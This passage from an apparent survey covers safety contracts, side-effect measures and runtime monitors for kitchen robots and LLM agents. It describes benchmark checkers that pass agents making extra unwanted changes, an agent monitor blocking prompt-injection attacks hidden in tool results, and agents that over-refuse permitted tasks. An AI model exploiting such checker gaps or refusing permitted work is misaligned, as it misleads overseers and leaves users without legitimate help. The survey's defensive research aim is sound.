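Software agents allow a cleaner test of such clauses than a kitchen robot does, because a program can read the stored data before and after a run. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the checking programs of two benchmarks for language-model agents: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which consists of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs so that they still did the requested work but also changed something else, confirmed the extra change independently, and recorded whether the benchmark's checker detected it.

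In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. In the edited run, one request was sent twice. AppWorld's tests check that only permitted tables changed and that old requests are intact. The requests table is allowed to change, and no test counted its new rows. Across 48 tasks, the tests passed six confirmed duplicates, all from two task templates. With one count added per template, the tests rejected all six and still passed every correct run.

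A script in WorkArena sets a flag in the web page when an agent fills in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and the flag is lost. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field. When it ran after every field, it caught 16 of 24 such runs and passed the 8 in which a text or reference field came last.

Both checkers judged the requested work well. Of 261 runs with planted omissions or wrong values, they rejected 252. The other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already right.

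Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the counts show that the gaps exist but not how common they are. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons gave no usable result. Abrich also has a commercial interest in the finding, as founder and chief executive of OpenAdapt.AI, which develops tools for checking whether an automated action had its intended effect. The code and evidence are public, so others can repeat the tests.

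Such gaps also matter for training. Three published reinforcement learning methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments, and their formulas give full reward even when a payment is duplicated. Similarly, a "switch hob" policy trained on the reward "front ring on" loses no reward if it also turns on the rear ring. Abrich trained no policy, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit these gaps.

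### Sorting side effects

A list of permitted changes treats a nudged spoon and a lit ring alike. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and classify them by seven properties. The two hazards from the kitchen run would be classified like this:

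| Property | Handle over the edge | Ring left on |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High if a child pulls the pan down | High if something catches fire |
| Reversibility | Reversible until someone is hurt | Reversible until something burns |
| Avoidability | Avoidable | Unavoidable while the soup warms, avoidable afterwards |
| Frequency | Depends on how the gripper holds the pan | Every time the plan lacks a second call |
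| Stochasticity | Probabilistic | Deterministic, given the plan |
| Observability | Visible to the camera, absent from the object list | Visible from the knob |
| Exclusivity (does it block the task?) | No | No |

The last row explains why both hazards escaped notice. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, side effects that block the task are relatively easy to identify, but those that don't affect the task are hard to find at design time. The hazards in SafeGate's scenarios where danger is left for someone later didn't affect the task either. Even when a robot detects a side effect, it may not recognise it as unwanted. For example, it may detect a scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people object to scratches.

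The other rows help the reader choose a clause. A deadline works for a ring that does no harm for ten minutes, but not for a glass that the arm has already broken.

### Rules about named hazards

An invariant over a named hazard has the form "always not (hazard)". The designer describes a dangerous state once, and no skill may bring it about, whatever its list of permitted changes says. For the pan:

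> always (ring on and pan on ring → handle inside edge)

Since a learned skill doesn't always do what its maker intended, the planner also has to consider its less fortunate outcomes. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, extended a planner called Tumato to do this. Each action has one nominal effect, the intended outcome, and may have alternative effects, which are unintended but foreseeable. Tumato relies only on nominal effects to reach the goal. For safety it considers both:

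> action a is allowed in state s ⇔ every nominal or alternative outcome of a in s satisfies all the state rules

Suppose the nominal effect of "place pan" is a pan on the ring with its handle inside the edge, and the alternative effect is the same pan with its handle sticking out. While the ring is cold, both outcomes satisfy the rule, so Tumato can plan the call. If the handle ends up outside, "switch hob, on" would break the rule, so the plan has to include moving the handle inside first. After the pouring, the ring is hot, and putting the pan back could break the rule. Tumato would need to find another place for the pan, such as a cold ring, to free the gripper to turn the knob. It would therefore rule out the original plan at two points. SkillWrapper would instead have learned the two outcomes as separate operators and let the planner pick the favourable one.

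Without the condition "ring on", the rule would forbid "place pan" altogether, because the action's alternative outcome would always violate it. Tumato would then report that no safe policy exists.

Tumato's guarantee doesn't cover outcomes missing from its model, such as "place pan" also brushing the rear knob. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest collecting alternative effects from experts or from long operation, but rare ones take many trials to appear. A language model could propose some. However, *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on household hazards and found that predicting the preconditions and effects of actions was one of their weakest points. The best model produced complete working plans only 44.7 percent of the time. Those models date from before mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

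Tumato computes an action for every possible state in advance. This took 2 to 3 seconds for a factory robot with 32 states and about 75 seconds for a model with 2,688 states. Twenty yes-or-no predicates give about a million states. Vermaelen and Holvoet also leave time out of the model and use durations only to choose the quickest way back to safety, so the rules can't limit how long the ring stays on.

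### A penalty on measured impact

Some researchers have tried to do without a list of hazards by measuring how much a robot changes the world and training it to change little. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

> reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The number β sets the price of an impact. It has to be high enough that the robot walks around a vase and low enough that it still breaks eggs for an omelette. The distance d can be relative reachability:

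> d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. It is 1 if the robot is already in s, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if s is unreachable. If the arm knocks a glass off the worktop and breaks it, every state with that glass intact becomes unreachable, so d rises without anyone having written a rule about glasses. Breaking a hundred glasses raises d further.

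The second measure, attainable utility, uses a set of reward functions r instead of states:

> d = average over all r of |V(baseline, r) − V(actual, r)|

V(x, r) is the most reward of kind r that the robot could still collect from state x. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that penalizing changes in V also makes an agent easier to switch off, because avoiding shutdown greatly changes what the agent can attain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the measure, scaled to the size of the attainable rewards.

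A poorly chosen baseline can give the robot bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives a penalty when a person eats the soup, because eating can't be reversed, and so has a reason to take the bowl away. In a small simulated restaurant, agents trained this way removed a dish before the customer could eat it. If the baseline is how the world would be if the robot had never acted, the robot has a reason to undo its own work. One such agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt, where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. To capture delayed effects, they project the two resulting states forward as if the robot did nothing more.

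This baseline fails on the hob. When the robot switches the ring on, the projection predicts a burnt pan, and the robot is penalised at once, whether or not it later switches the ring off. After that, leaving the ring on counts as doing nothing and has zero penalty, so switching it off can't reduce the penalty. With attainable utility, switching it off may add a penalty, because that measure counts improvements as changes too. Depending on β, the robot either refuses to warm the soup or has no reason to switch the ring off afterwards. The penalty also fails to protect the handle, because one nudge restores it and nearly every state stays reachable.

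Krakovna and colleagues don't claim a complete solution, and they tested their measures only in grid worlds, where a program can enumerate every state. A penalty is also weaker than a guarantee, because a large enough task reward outweighs it. A designer could set an upper limit on d in the contract, but would then have to decide how much impact is acceptable for the sake of a bowl of soup.

### Duties with deadlines

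The ring causes its harm long after "switch hob" has finished. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) is a language for robot skills in which each skill has preconditions, invariants, a time interval, and separate effects for success and failure. A drone's takeoff, for example, must last between one and three seconds, and the battery must not become critical during it. The software checks the invariants only while the command runs, so an invariant of "switch hob" would lapse after about five seconds.

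A duty with a deadline can outlast the skill:

> always (hob on → within 600 seconds, hob off)

The system's contract already had a shorter deadline, 60 seconds from the moment the soup is in the bowl. But if the user calls out after four minutes that a sandwich would do, the soup never reaches the bowl, so that duty never arises. The 600-second duty still applies because it depends only on the state of the hob.

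Another part of the system then has to take over this duty. The planner is the obvious candidate, because it persists when a plan is discarded, but a language model that writes a new plan for a sandwich may well omit switching off the hob. Tumato's conditional goals help because they apply to a state, however the robot reached it. An example is "if the hob is on and no food is on it, switch it off". Such a goal has no deadline, though, and a goal with higher priority could postpone it.

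The duty can instead go into a record that the language model cannot edit, like the unresolved obligations in ADF-EA. Ordinary code would then accept a new plan only if the plan settles every open duty in time. Suppose the sandwich request comes 400 seconds after the ring went on. Fetching bread takes 120 seconds, slicing it takes 90 and switching off the ring takes 5. In that order, the ring goes off at 615 seconds, which is too late, so the code rejects the plan. If the robot switches off the ring before fetching the bread, the ring goes off at 405 seconds.

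The 600-second clock has to keep running when the plan changes. If each new plan restarted it, a user who kept changing their mind could keep the ring on indefinitely. The duty should also end when a person takes over the cooking, or the robot will switch off a ring that someone is using. The handover must be recorded, since a person standing near the hob may not know that it is on. If the planner crashes, only a component that can act without it, such as the power timer, can still meet the deadline.

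### A contract for "switch hob, on"

A full contract for the skill draws on several of these methods.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Assumption, at the start | The gripper is empty and the front knob is within reach |
| Assumption, at the start | The pan of soup is on the front ring with its handle inside the edge |
| Assumption, throughout | The object list shows nothing but the pan within 15 cm of the ring |
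| Assumption, throughout | Nobody else touches the pan or the knobs |
| Guarantee, effects | Within 5 seconds the ring is on and the skill reports success, or the ring is off and it reports failure |
| Guarantee, permitted changes | Only the front knob, the front ring, the pan's temperature, the arm's position and the record of duties change |
| Guarantee, hazard | The arm touches nothing but the front knob |
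| Guarantee, duty | Before the arm touches the knob, the record contains "front ring off within 600 seconds" |

The skill records the duty before turning the knob, so that the duty is on record even if the learned policy turns the knob and wrongly reports failure. The skill can't guarantee that the ring will be off in ten minutes, so the planner's contract must guarantee that within 595 seconds of the entry, the ring is off or the planner has called "switch hob, off".

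In the original run, the pan's handle stuck out when the planner called "switch hob". The second assumption is false there, so a planner that respects preconditions has to correct the pan's position first. If the planner makes the call anyway, the skill's guarantees don't apply, and the planner is at fault. But the contract covers only the moment of switching on. After the pouring, "place pan" returned the pan to a ring that was already hot, long after "switch hob" had finished. Only the invariant about hot rings and handles covers that second placement.

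Next, suppose a *child comes in* after 200 seconds. The contract allows the ring to stay hot for another 400. Adding "no child enters the kitchen" to the assumptions of the planner's contract would make matters worse, because the child's arrival would then release the planner from its duty to switch the ring off at all. The arrival belongs in the guarantee, as the trigger of a shorter duty:

> always (child in kitchen and hob on → within 20 seconds, hob off or an adult at the hob)

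Twenty seconds would give the robot time to put down a bowl and reach the knob. The system can meet this new guarantee only if the perception module reports a child within a few seconds, so that becomes a new requirement for the module.

Finally, suppose a tea towel lies beside the ring and the perception module has never learned to recognise towels. The object list has no entry for the towel, so the assumption about the surrounding 15 cm holds. The skill turns on the right ring, touches nothing else and records its duty. After six minutes the towel starts to smoulder, even though every component has kept its contract.

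No other formula over the same variables would help. If a run with the towel and a run without it give all the contract's variables the same values at every step, the contract must permit both or forbid both, and forbidding both would mean the robot could never warm soup. The other methods have the same limit. A list of permitted changes covers only predicates that have been defined, Tumato's rules cover only the states in its model, and an impact measure can't measure the loss of a towel that its states don't include.

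The designer can add a predicate that excludes towels without having thought of them. "The area around the ring is bare worktop" is false if a towel, a newspaper or a bag of flour is lying there, and a depth camera could check it without recognising any of them. The predicate would still not rule out a towel hanging from the cooker hood.

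## Detecting a broken contract while the robot runs

A contract defines which runs are acceptable, but a robot needs monitors to check whether the current run is one of them. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that engineers can verify in advance that a component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, but they can't verify the assumption until the component is in its actual environment. They propose verifying guarantees before deployment and monitoring assumptions afterwards. A learned skill's guarantee is usually based on a limited number of trials, so it needs a monitor as well.

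### A monitor for each half of the contract

"Place pan" assumes that the ring stays clear and that nobody touches the pan, and it guarantees a tilt of at most ten degrees. A single monitor for the formula "assumption implies guarantee" would report nothing when a child slides a chopping board onto the ring, because a broken assumption satisfies the implication. A warning is most useful at that moment, while the pan is still in the air and nothing has spilled. Separate monitors for the assumption and the guarantee can distinguish four situations: both hold, only the assumption is broken, only the guarantee is broken, or both are broken.

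| Assumption | Guarantee | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | The contract is intact |
| broken | holds | No harm yet, but the skill no longer has to keep the pan level |
| holds | broken | The skill is at fault |
| broken | broken | The fault may lie with whoever broke the assumption |

Some of these monitors would be redundant. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) monitors only guarantees, because in a verified chain each component's guarantee already implies the next one's assumption. For example, "pour" guarantees the soup level that "carry" assumes, so one check covers both. But no component guarantees that nobody touches the pan. The paper acknowledges that an unmet assumption may be the root cause of a broken guarantee, but leaves reporting the two separately to future work. A designer can therefore monitor every guarantee and only those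 assumptions that depend on the outside world.

Sokolsky and colleagues point out that a software library may change the format of information about the environment before it reaches a component, so a monitor inside the component checks the converted data. They therefore verify beforehand that an alarm from the monitor would correspond to a real violation of the assumption. But in the kitchen, a neural network converts camera images into the object list, and nobody can prove that this conversion is correct.

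### What an unfinished run can settle

A monitor has only the run so far, which is enough to decide some formulas but not others.

| Formula | Can an unfinished run confirm it? | Can it refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| always (tilt at most 10°) | No | Yes, at the first larger tilt |
| eventually (soup on table) | Yes, when the soup arrives | No |
| always (hob on → eventually hob off) | No | No |
| always (soup in bowl → within 60 seconds, hob off) | No | Yes, when 60 seconds pass with the hob on |

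The third formula is the difficult one because, while the ring is on, the run would violate it if it ended now, but the robot can still satisfy it later. Researchers who study run-time monitoring handle this with four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far, and violated so far. A pending duty counts as violated so far. If the monitor treated it as a failure, the robot would have to stop whenever it switched on the hob, but if it treated it as a success, it would never report a ring that stayed on.

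When the run ends, a monitor can judge whether each pending duty was met, but a household robot may stay on for months. A deadline is more reliable than ending the run when the planner reports the task finished, because the deadline still expires if the planner crashes after the robot pours the soup.

### The verdicts of ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks assumptions and guarantees separately as it monitors an agent. It supervises language-model agents that act through software tools, for example to look up a customer or issue a refund. A planner that calls a robot's skills has much the same interface.

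ContrAgent checks contracts written in temporal logic over simple tests such as "the agent calls the refund tool" and "the amount is at most 42 dollars". Assumptions may refer only to things the agent doesn't decide, such as tool results and user permissions. ContrAgent gives each contract one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | During the run | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption is permanently broken | The assumption failed |
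| FAIL | The guarantee is permanently broken and the assumption is not | The assumption held and the guarantee failed |
| ACTIVE | Neither is permanently broken | Both held |

A contract with a pending duty is ACTIVE. In the kitchen, the contract to turn off the hob would stay ACTIVE while the ring was on and change to FAIL if the session ended with the ring still on.

ContrAgent checks each tool call before it runs. If the call would permanently break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it and tells the agent which rule the call would break and, where possible, what to do first. It can also substitute a safer call or ask a person. Before a session ends, it reminds the agent of any pending duties, but it can't make the agent carry them out.

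The end-of-run verdicts don't depend on the order of events. If "place pan" spills soup and a child then touches the pan, a monitor working during the run reports FAIL at the spill, but a replay of the complete record gives IDLE. The later touch excuses the spill, as it did under the original set definition.

### Tests on software agents

Xiao and colleagues first tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service. The agent should complete permitted tasks, and either it or its supervisor should block forbidden ones. All four setups used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

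| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked only 45 percent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. The difference also grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, agents with the procedure in their prompt refused so often that they completed only 18 percent of the permitted tasks.

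The contracts came from the benchmark's own procedures, so the rules were unusually complete and precise. ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, where it caught about 75 percent of the unsafe runs. False alarms stayed below 1 percent for 19 of the models. When the researchers gave the checker perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the detection rate rose only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent. They conclude that gaps in the contracts, not misread events, caused the misses.

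Another test used recorded runs in which attackers hid instructions in tool results. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Of the attacks it missed, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written reply. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, it flagged 87 percent of the unsafe ones, and 97 percent of its flags were correct.

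The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally grades customer-service agents only by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 reached the right state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain. When breaking a rule also counted as failure, there was no task on which it passed all four attempts. Much of the drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the pass rate was 19 to 59 percent. The soup run would also pass if graded only by its final state, because the soup reached the table.

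ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, and two of its three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio. None of the four benchmarks tests whether ContrAgent correctly attributes a failure to the environment. Its checks are also easier than a robot's, because software records every tool call exactly. A kitchen monitor can read in a log that the planner called "switch hob", but it needs sensors to determine whether the ring is off.

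### Numerical margins

Many of a robot's contracts limit physical quantities, and a monitor can report how close such a quantity is to its limit. In signal temporal logic, this number is called robustness. It is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. Damera and colleagues compute it as follows:

- For a comparison such as "tilt at most 10°", the margin is the distance from the limit, here 10 minus the tilt.
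- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest margin of its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over all steps, and "eventually" takes the largest within its time interval.

If the pan tilts by 4, 7 and 9 degrees at successive steps, the margins are 6, 3 and 1 degrees, and the margin of "always (tilt at most 10°)" is the smallest of these, 1 degree. The contract still holds, but the shrinking margin is a reason for the robot to slow down. At exactly 10 degrees, the margin is zero for both the formula and its negation. Damera and colleagues therefore take the verdict from ordinary yes-or-no logic and report the margin alongside it.

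A designer must compare a margin with the sensor's error. If the tilt reading can be off by 2 degrees, a margin of 1 degree does not show that the pan is within its limit. The designer also has to scale quantities with different units before combining their margins, for instance by dividing each by the amount that would be dangerous. Without scaling, a handle 4 cm inside the edge and a tilt 2 degrees below its limit have a joint margin of 2, which has no clear meaning because it mixes centimeters and degrees.

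Margins also don't measure the time left before a deadline. For "within 60 seconds, hob off", the margin depends on the knob's position, so if nobody touches the knob, the margin is the same after 5 seconds as after 55. The designer can make the margin count down by adding a clock that starts when the soup is in the bowl and requiring the clock's reading to stay below 60 while the hob is on.

### Predicting a violation from a model

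A monitor can sometimes report a violation before it happens if it has a model of what the robot may do next. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, built such a monitor from a model in CSP, a notation for the order in which a system's events may occur. After each event, the software first checks whether the run still fits the model. If it does, the software considers every continuation the model allows and returns one of four verdicts:

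- Rejected: the run no longer fits the model, so no prediction is possible.
- True: every remaining continuation satisfies the property.
- False: every remaining continuation violates it.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy it and some don't.

Suppose the model of the soup task is the planner's original six-step plan, after which the planner declares the task finished. No step turns off the hob. Once the planner has switched the hob on, every continuation the model allows violates "eventually hob off", so the monitor can report the violation immediately. An ordinary monitor can't detect this violation until the run ends, and a monitor for the 60-second rule would report the problem only a minute after the pouring.

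Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance if it measures high radiation. Eight events before the end of a normal mission, the monitor could confirm that the rover would cover all inspection points. After a high reading, the monitor reported that the mission could not be completed, and the rover aborted it two events later. These verdicts hold only if the rover behaves as the model describes. The monitor does not predict a failed sensor or a jammed wheel.

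The rover's monitor took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. In artificial tests with densely connected models, the time per event rose from about 0.3 milliseconds for 10 states to about 700 milliseconds for 200 states. The 200-state models also needed more than six minutes of preparation. A six-step plan is small enough to monitor this way, but a full model of a kitchen is far too large. If a language model changes the plan halfway through, the monitor rejects the run and can't predict anything until it has a new model of the plan.

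### Who spilled the soup?

When several contracts fail in one run, an engineer wants to know which component to repair. Damera and colleagues attribute a failure to a component only if its assumption had held at every step up to and including the one at which the failure became certain. If another component had broken that assumption by then, they attribute the failure to that component instead.

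Suppose soup spills because the pan tilts by 14 degrees in the sixth second. "Place pan" guarantees a tilt of at most 10 degrees and an arm speed of at most 0.2 m/s. It assumes that nobody touches the pan and that the perception module satisfies its contract. Perception guarantees a position error of at most 1 cm as long as the arm is slow.

| What happened, in order | Who is responsible for the spill |
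|---|---|
| The pan tilts, and a child touches it 13 seconds later | "Place pan" |
| A child pulls the handle, then the pan tilts | The child, as part of the environment |
| The arm is slow, perception errs by 4 cm, then the pan tilts | Perception |
| The arm moves at 0.5 m/s, perception errs by 4 cm, then the pan tilts | "Place pan", because it broke perception's assumption |
| The arm is slow, perception errs by 4 cm, the arm speeds up to follow the error, then the pan tilts | Perception |

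The last two rows contain the same three faults in a different order. Judging the run as a whole would put "place pan" at fault in both cases, because the arm was fast at some point and perception's guarantee therefore did not apply.

Sometimes the touch and the tilt first appear in the same step of the record. Damera and colleagues give such failures a separate verdict, "same-tick". For the warehouse robot's collisions with its clearance limit, they settled ties by a fixed order that put the environment first. A team that wanted to be strict about a learned skill could reverse this convention. Recording more often would make ties rarer.

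The rule identifies which contract broke first, but the first break is not always the cause. If the child brushes the handle in the first second without moving the pan, the rule excuses "place pan" for everything it spills afterwards. Deadlines create a similar loophole. The duty to turn off the hob fails only when its 60 seconds are up, so a broken assumption in the 59th second excuses a planner that had done nothing about the hob until then. A designer can limit both problems by starting a new contract with each skill call and by making assumptions specific, such as "nobody pushes the pan with more than a light touch".

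An earlier paper, *Who is to Blame?* (2019), applies the same idea to programs that communicate over a network. Each program has its own monitor, which reports "my fault" or "not my fault" without contacting the others. This works only if each monitor assumes no more than the other monitors enforce, and the paper had no automatic way to check that. Local monitors would be convenient for a robot with parts from several suppliers, because no supplier would have to reveal its internal signals.

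In the warehouse study, the program that assigned responsibility had the simulator's exact record of the robot's and the worker's positions. A real kitchen has no such record. If perception misplaces the pan by 4 cm, the object list contains the wrong position, and a monitor that reads only this list can't detect the error.

### How false alarms add up

Most monitors in a kitchen would depend on learned perception, and even a low error rate becomes a problem when the robot checks often. Suppose a camera-based check wrongly reports a violation 1 percent of the time, and the robot runs it 50 times per task. If the errors are independent, the chance that a good run has no false alarm is

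> 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the monitor stops about 39 percent of good runs. To stop only 1 percent of them, each check could give a false alarm no more than about once in 5,000 times.

The errors may well not be independent. A reflection on the pan can cause false alarms in several images in a row, concentrating them in fewer runs. Depending on how the errors cluster, a 1 percent error rate could affect from 1 to 50 percent of good runs. If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false stops to less than 0.5 percent. This requirement would help much less against a reflection that lasts for seconds, and it also delays the response to a real violation.

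Even when a monitor catches every violation, most of its alarms can be false. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain a real violation, a monitor with the error rate above catches all 50 but also stops about 375 of the 950 good runs, so only about 12 percent of its alarms are real. A household that gets more than seven false alarms for every real one may well turn the monitor off.

### Checks at the wrong time or place

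Checking less often reduces false alarms but leaves gaps. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a verifier that checks a skill's precondition before the skill starts and its effect after it ends. One gap the paper mentions is a person putting an object into the gripper just after the first check. SafeGate's monitor also checks its conditions before and after each action.

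Preconditions and effects describe only the states before and after an action, so checking them misses a pan that tilts while the robot moves it, or a knob that the arm turns and then turns back. The hob can also become dangerous while the robot waits between actions, when no check is due.

*FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, also checks during the action. Each skill has a "monitor contract" that lists its preconditions, success condition and failure conditions. One software agent regularly classifies the skill as in progress, successful or failed, and a failure interrupts it. If a designer lists "pan tilted more than ten degrees" as a failure condition, this kind of monitor can catch the spill. However, it has no separate category for a broken assumption. It also runs only while a skill is running, so duties that outlast the skill need a separate monitor.

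More frequent checks don't help if the camera can't see the relevant place. While the arm holds the pan over the hob, the pan may hide the rear knob from the camera, and this is when the arm is most likely to brush the knob. A monitor can give predicates a third value, "not observed", in addition to true and false. For the duty to turn off the hob, the monitor should treat "not observed" as "still on". But treating every hidden object as a violation would stop the robot constantly.

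A few important predicates are simpler to check without the camera. A power meter can measure whether the hob is on even when something stands in front of it, and a force sensor in the wrist can detect that the arm has touched something. These sensors also fail for different reasons than the vision network, so they can reveal errors that a second check on the same images would repeat.

### Detectors for failing policies

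Another approach is to monitor the learned policy itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. When such a model produces a motion, its network computes long lists of internal numbers. The researchers found that these numbers looked similar in failing runs across different tasks, and trained a small network to turn them into a failure score. They trained it on successful and failed runs, with one label per run.

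The researchers measured how well the score separated failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. Averaged over four simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE reached 81 to 82 percent on training tasks and 77 to 78 percent on new ones. The best alternative reached 74 percent on new tasks.

SAFE also addresses repeated checks. It sets an alarm threshold for each moment of a run, based on the scores in earlier successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs contains *any* alarm. With that share set at 5 percent, 50 checks per run would stop at most about one successful run in twenty. This holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold and suggests that it transfers well to new tasks, because scores in successful runs stayed similar.

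Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Thresholds set only to limit false alarms met their target on new tasks in at most 21 percent of training runs. Their detector, VLA-TuG, sets its threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures, and produces no threshold if it can't do both. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 training runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, the false-alarm limit always held on familiar tasks, and held on new tasks in 40 to 86 percent of cases.

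VLA-TuG learns from the part of a run before the failure, so it can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. The following figures give the share of failures that each detector caught before or as they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent of good runs. A detector that picked runs at random and raised an alarm at the start would score 20 percent.

| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
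|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 simulation, policy π0.5 | 75.5% | 34.9% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-10 simulation, policy GR00T | 74.1% | 51.2% | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X simulation, entire skill new | 62.5% | 30.1% | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 44.5% | 25.1% | 47.6% | 25.8% |

On new tasks with a real robot, both detectors did only slightly better than chance. The labels add some uncertainty because a language model determined from the videos when each failure began.

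VLA-TuG's two limits also give a minimum probability that an alarm is real, which was 58 to 71 percent in the tests. This figure depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a detector catches half of all failures and raises false alarms in 10 percent of good runs. If half of all runs fail, 83 percent of its alarms are real. If only one run in twenty fails, 21 percent of its alarms are real.

Neither detector checks a contract. Both learn from actual failures, so they do more than detect unfamiliar situations, and the SAFE paper argues against treating every new situation as a failure. A robot may handle an unfamiliar pan well. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is closer to measuring unfamiliarity, because it uses the model's uncertainty as the warning sign. VLA-TuG also names the likely type of failure, such as a bad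 grasp or a lack of progress, but these types don't correspond to clauses in a contract.

*ConditionNET* (2025) comes closer to detecting a broken contract. Its network takes an image and a description of an action, and classifies the image as satisfying the action's precondition, its effect, or neither. It can therefore detect that the pan is not on the ring, but not that the pan tilted on the way there.

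As in SkillWrapper's trials, a run of "place pan" counts as a success even if the handle sticks out. Since SAFE needs only one label per run, an engineer could relabel the runs where the handle sticks out as failures and retrain the detector. It might then learn to warn about the handle, if the policy's internal numbers depend at least partly on where the handle is.

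## What the robot does after a contract is broken

A monitor can report a tilted pan or a ring left on, but another component has to act on the report. Designers have four main options.

| Response | What it relies on | What happens to the soup | What happens to the hob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The monitor and the brakes | The robot abandons it | It stays as it is |
| Switch to a simpler trusted controller | A controller that works from every state it may inherit | The task pauses | It goes off only if that controller can reach the knob |
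| Replan | Enough skills whose contracts still hold | The task continues if a plan exists | The planner can still turn it off if "switch hob" works |
| Relax the assumption and repair the plan | A harmless relaxation and time to search | The task continues with new skills | It stays on during the search |

### When halting is dangerous

Obi and colleagues made SafeGate's halt permanent so that the planner can't override it. This is a sensible precaution with a language model that may keep proposing ways to continue, but it also blocks the calls that would make the kitchen safe. In the original run, "place pan" returned the empty pan to the hot ring with its handle sticking out. If the monitor enforced the rule about hot rings and handles, it would halt the robot just after the gripper let go. The arm could have pushed the handle in and turned off the ring, but after the halt the ring would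 stay hot until a person noticed.

A robot can also halt with a full pan in the air, and what happens next depends on how its motors stop. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. The last column of the table applies them to the kitchen.

| Category | What the stop does | With a full pan in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | The arm may sag or the gripper may open in mid-swing |
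| 1 | Brings the arm to rest, then cuts the power | The pan stays level at first, but the gripper may open when the power goes |
| 2 | Brings the arm to rest and keeps the power on | The arm holds the pan until someone takes it |

None of the three affects the hob, which has its own power supply.

Cutting the power is normally enough to make a fixed factory arm safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts such an arm, which stops harmlessly, with a balancing humanoid, which falls over. To stop safely, the humanoid needs a controller that keeps working, and no one can yet certify that kind of stop. Cutting the power can also be unsafe for a fixed arm, for example when it is holding hot soup.

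### A contract for stopping

A stop that needs a working controller is a skill like any other, and it works from some states but not from others. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, give each state x a value:

> V(x) = the probability that the stopping controller, started in x, reaches a stable resting pose in time, without a fall or forbidden collision on the way

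A state is safely stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. In contract terms, the assumption is that the robot is in such a state when the stop begins, and the guarantee is that it reaches the resting pose with probability at least α.

Nobody can compute V exactly for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues train a network to estimate it. A simulator starts from a state that occurred during normal operation, runs the stopping controller and records whether it succeeded. Most states are easy to stop from, so the software takes extra samples where the network's errors are largest. At run time, the robot stops as soon as the estimate falls below α, while a stop is still likely to work. The researchers deployed the monitor on a real humanoid, but only for a known task and environment.

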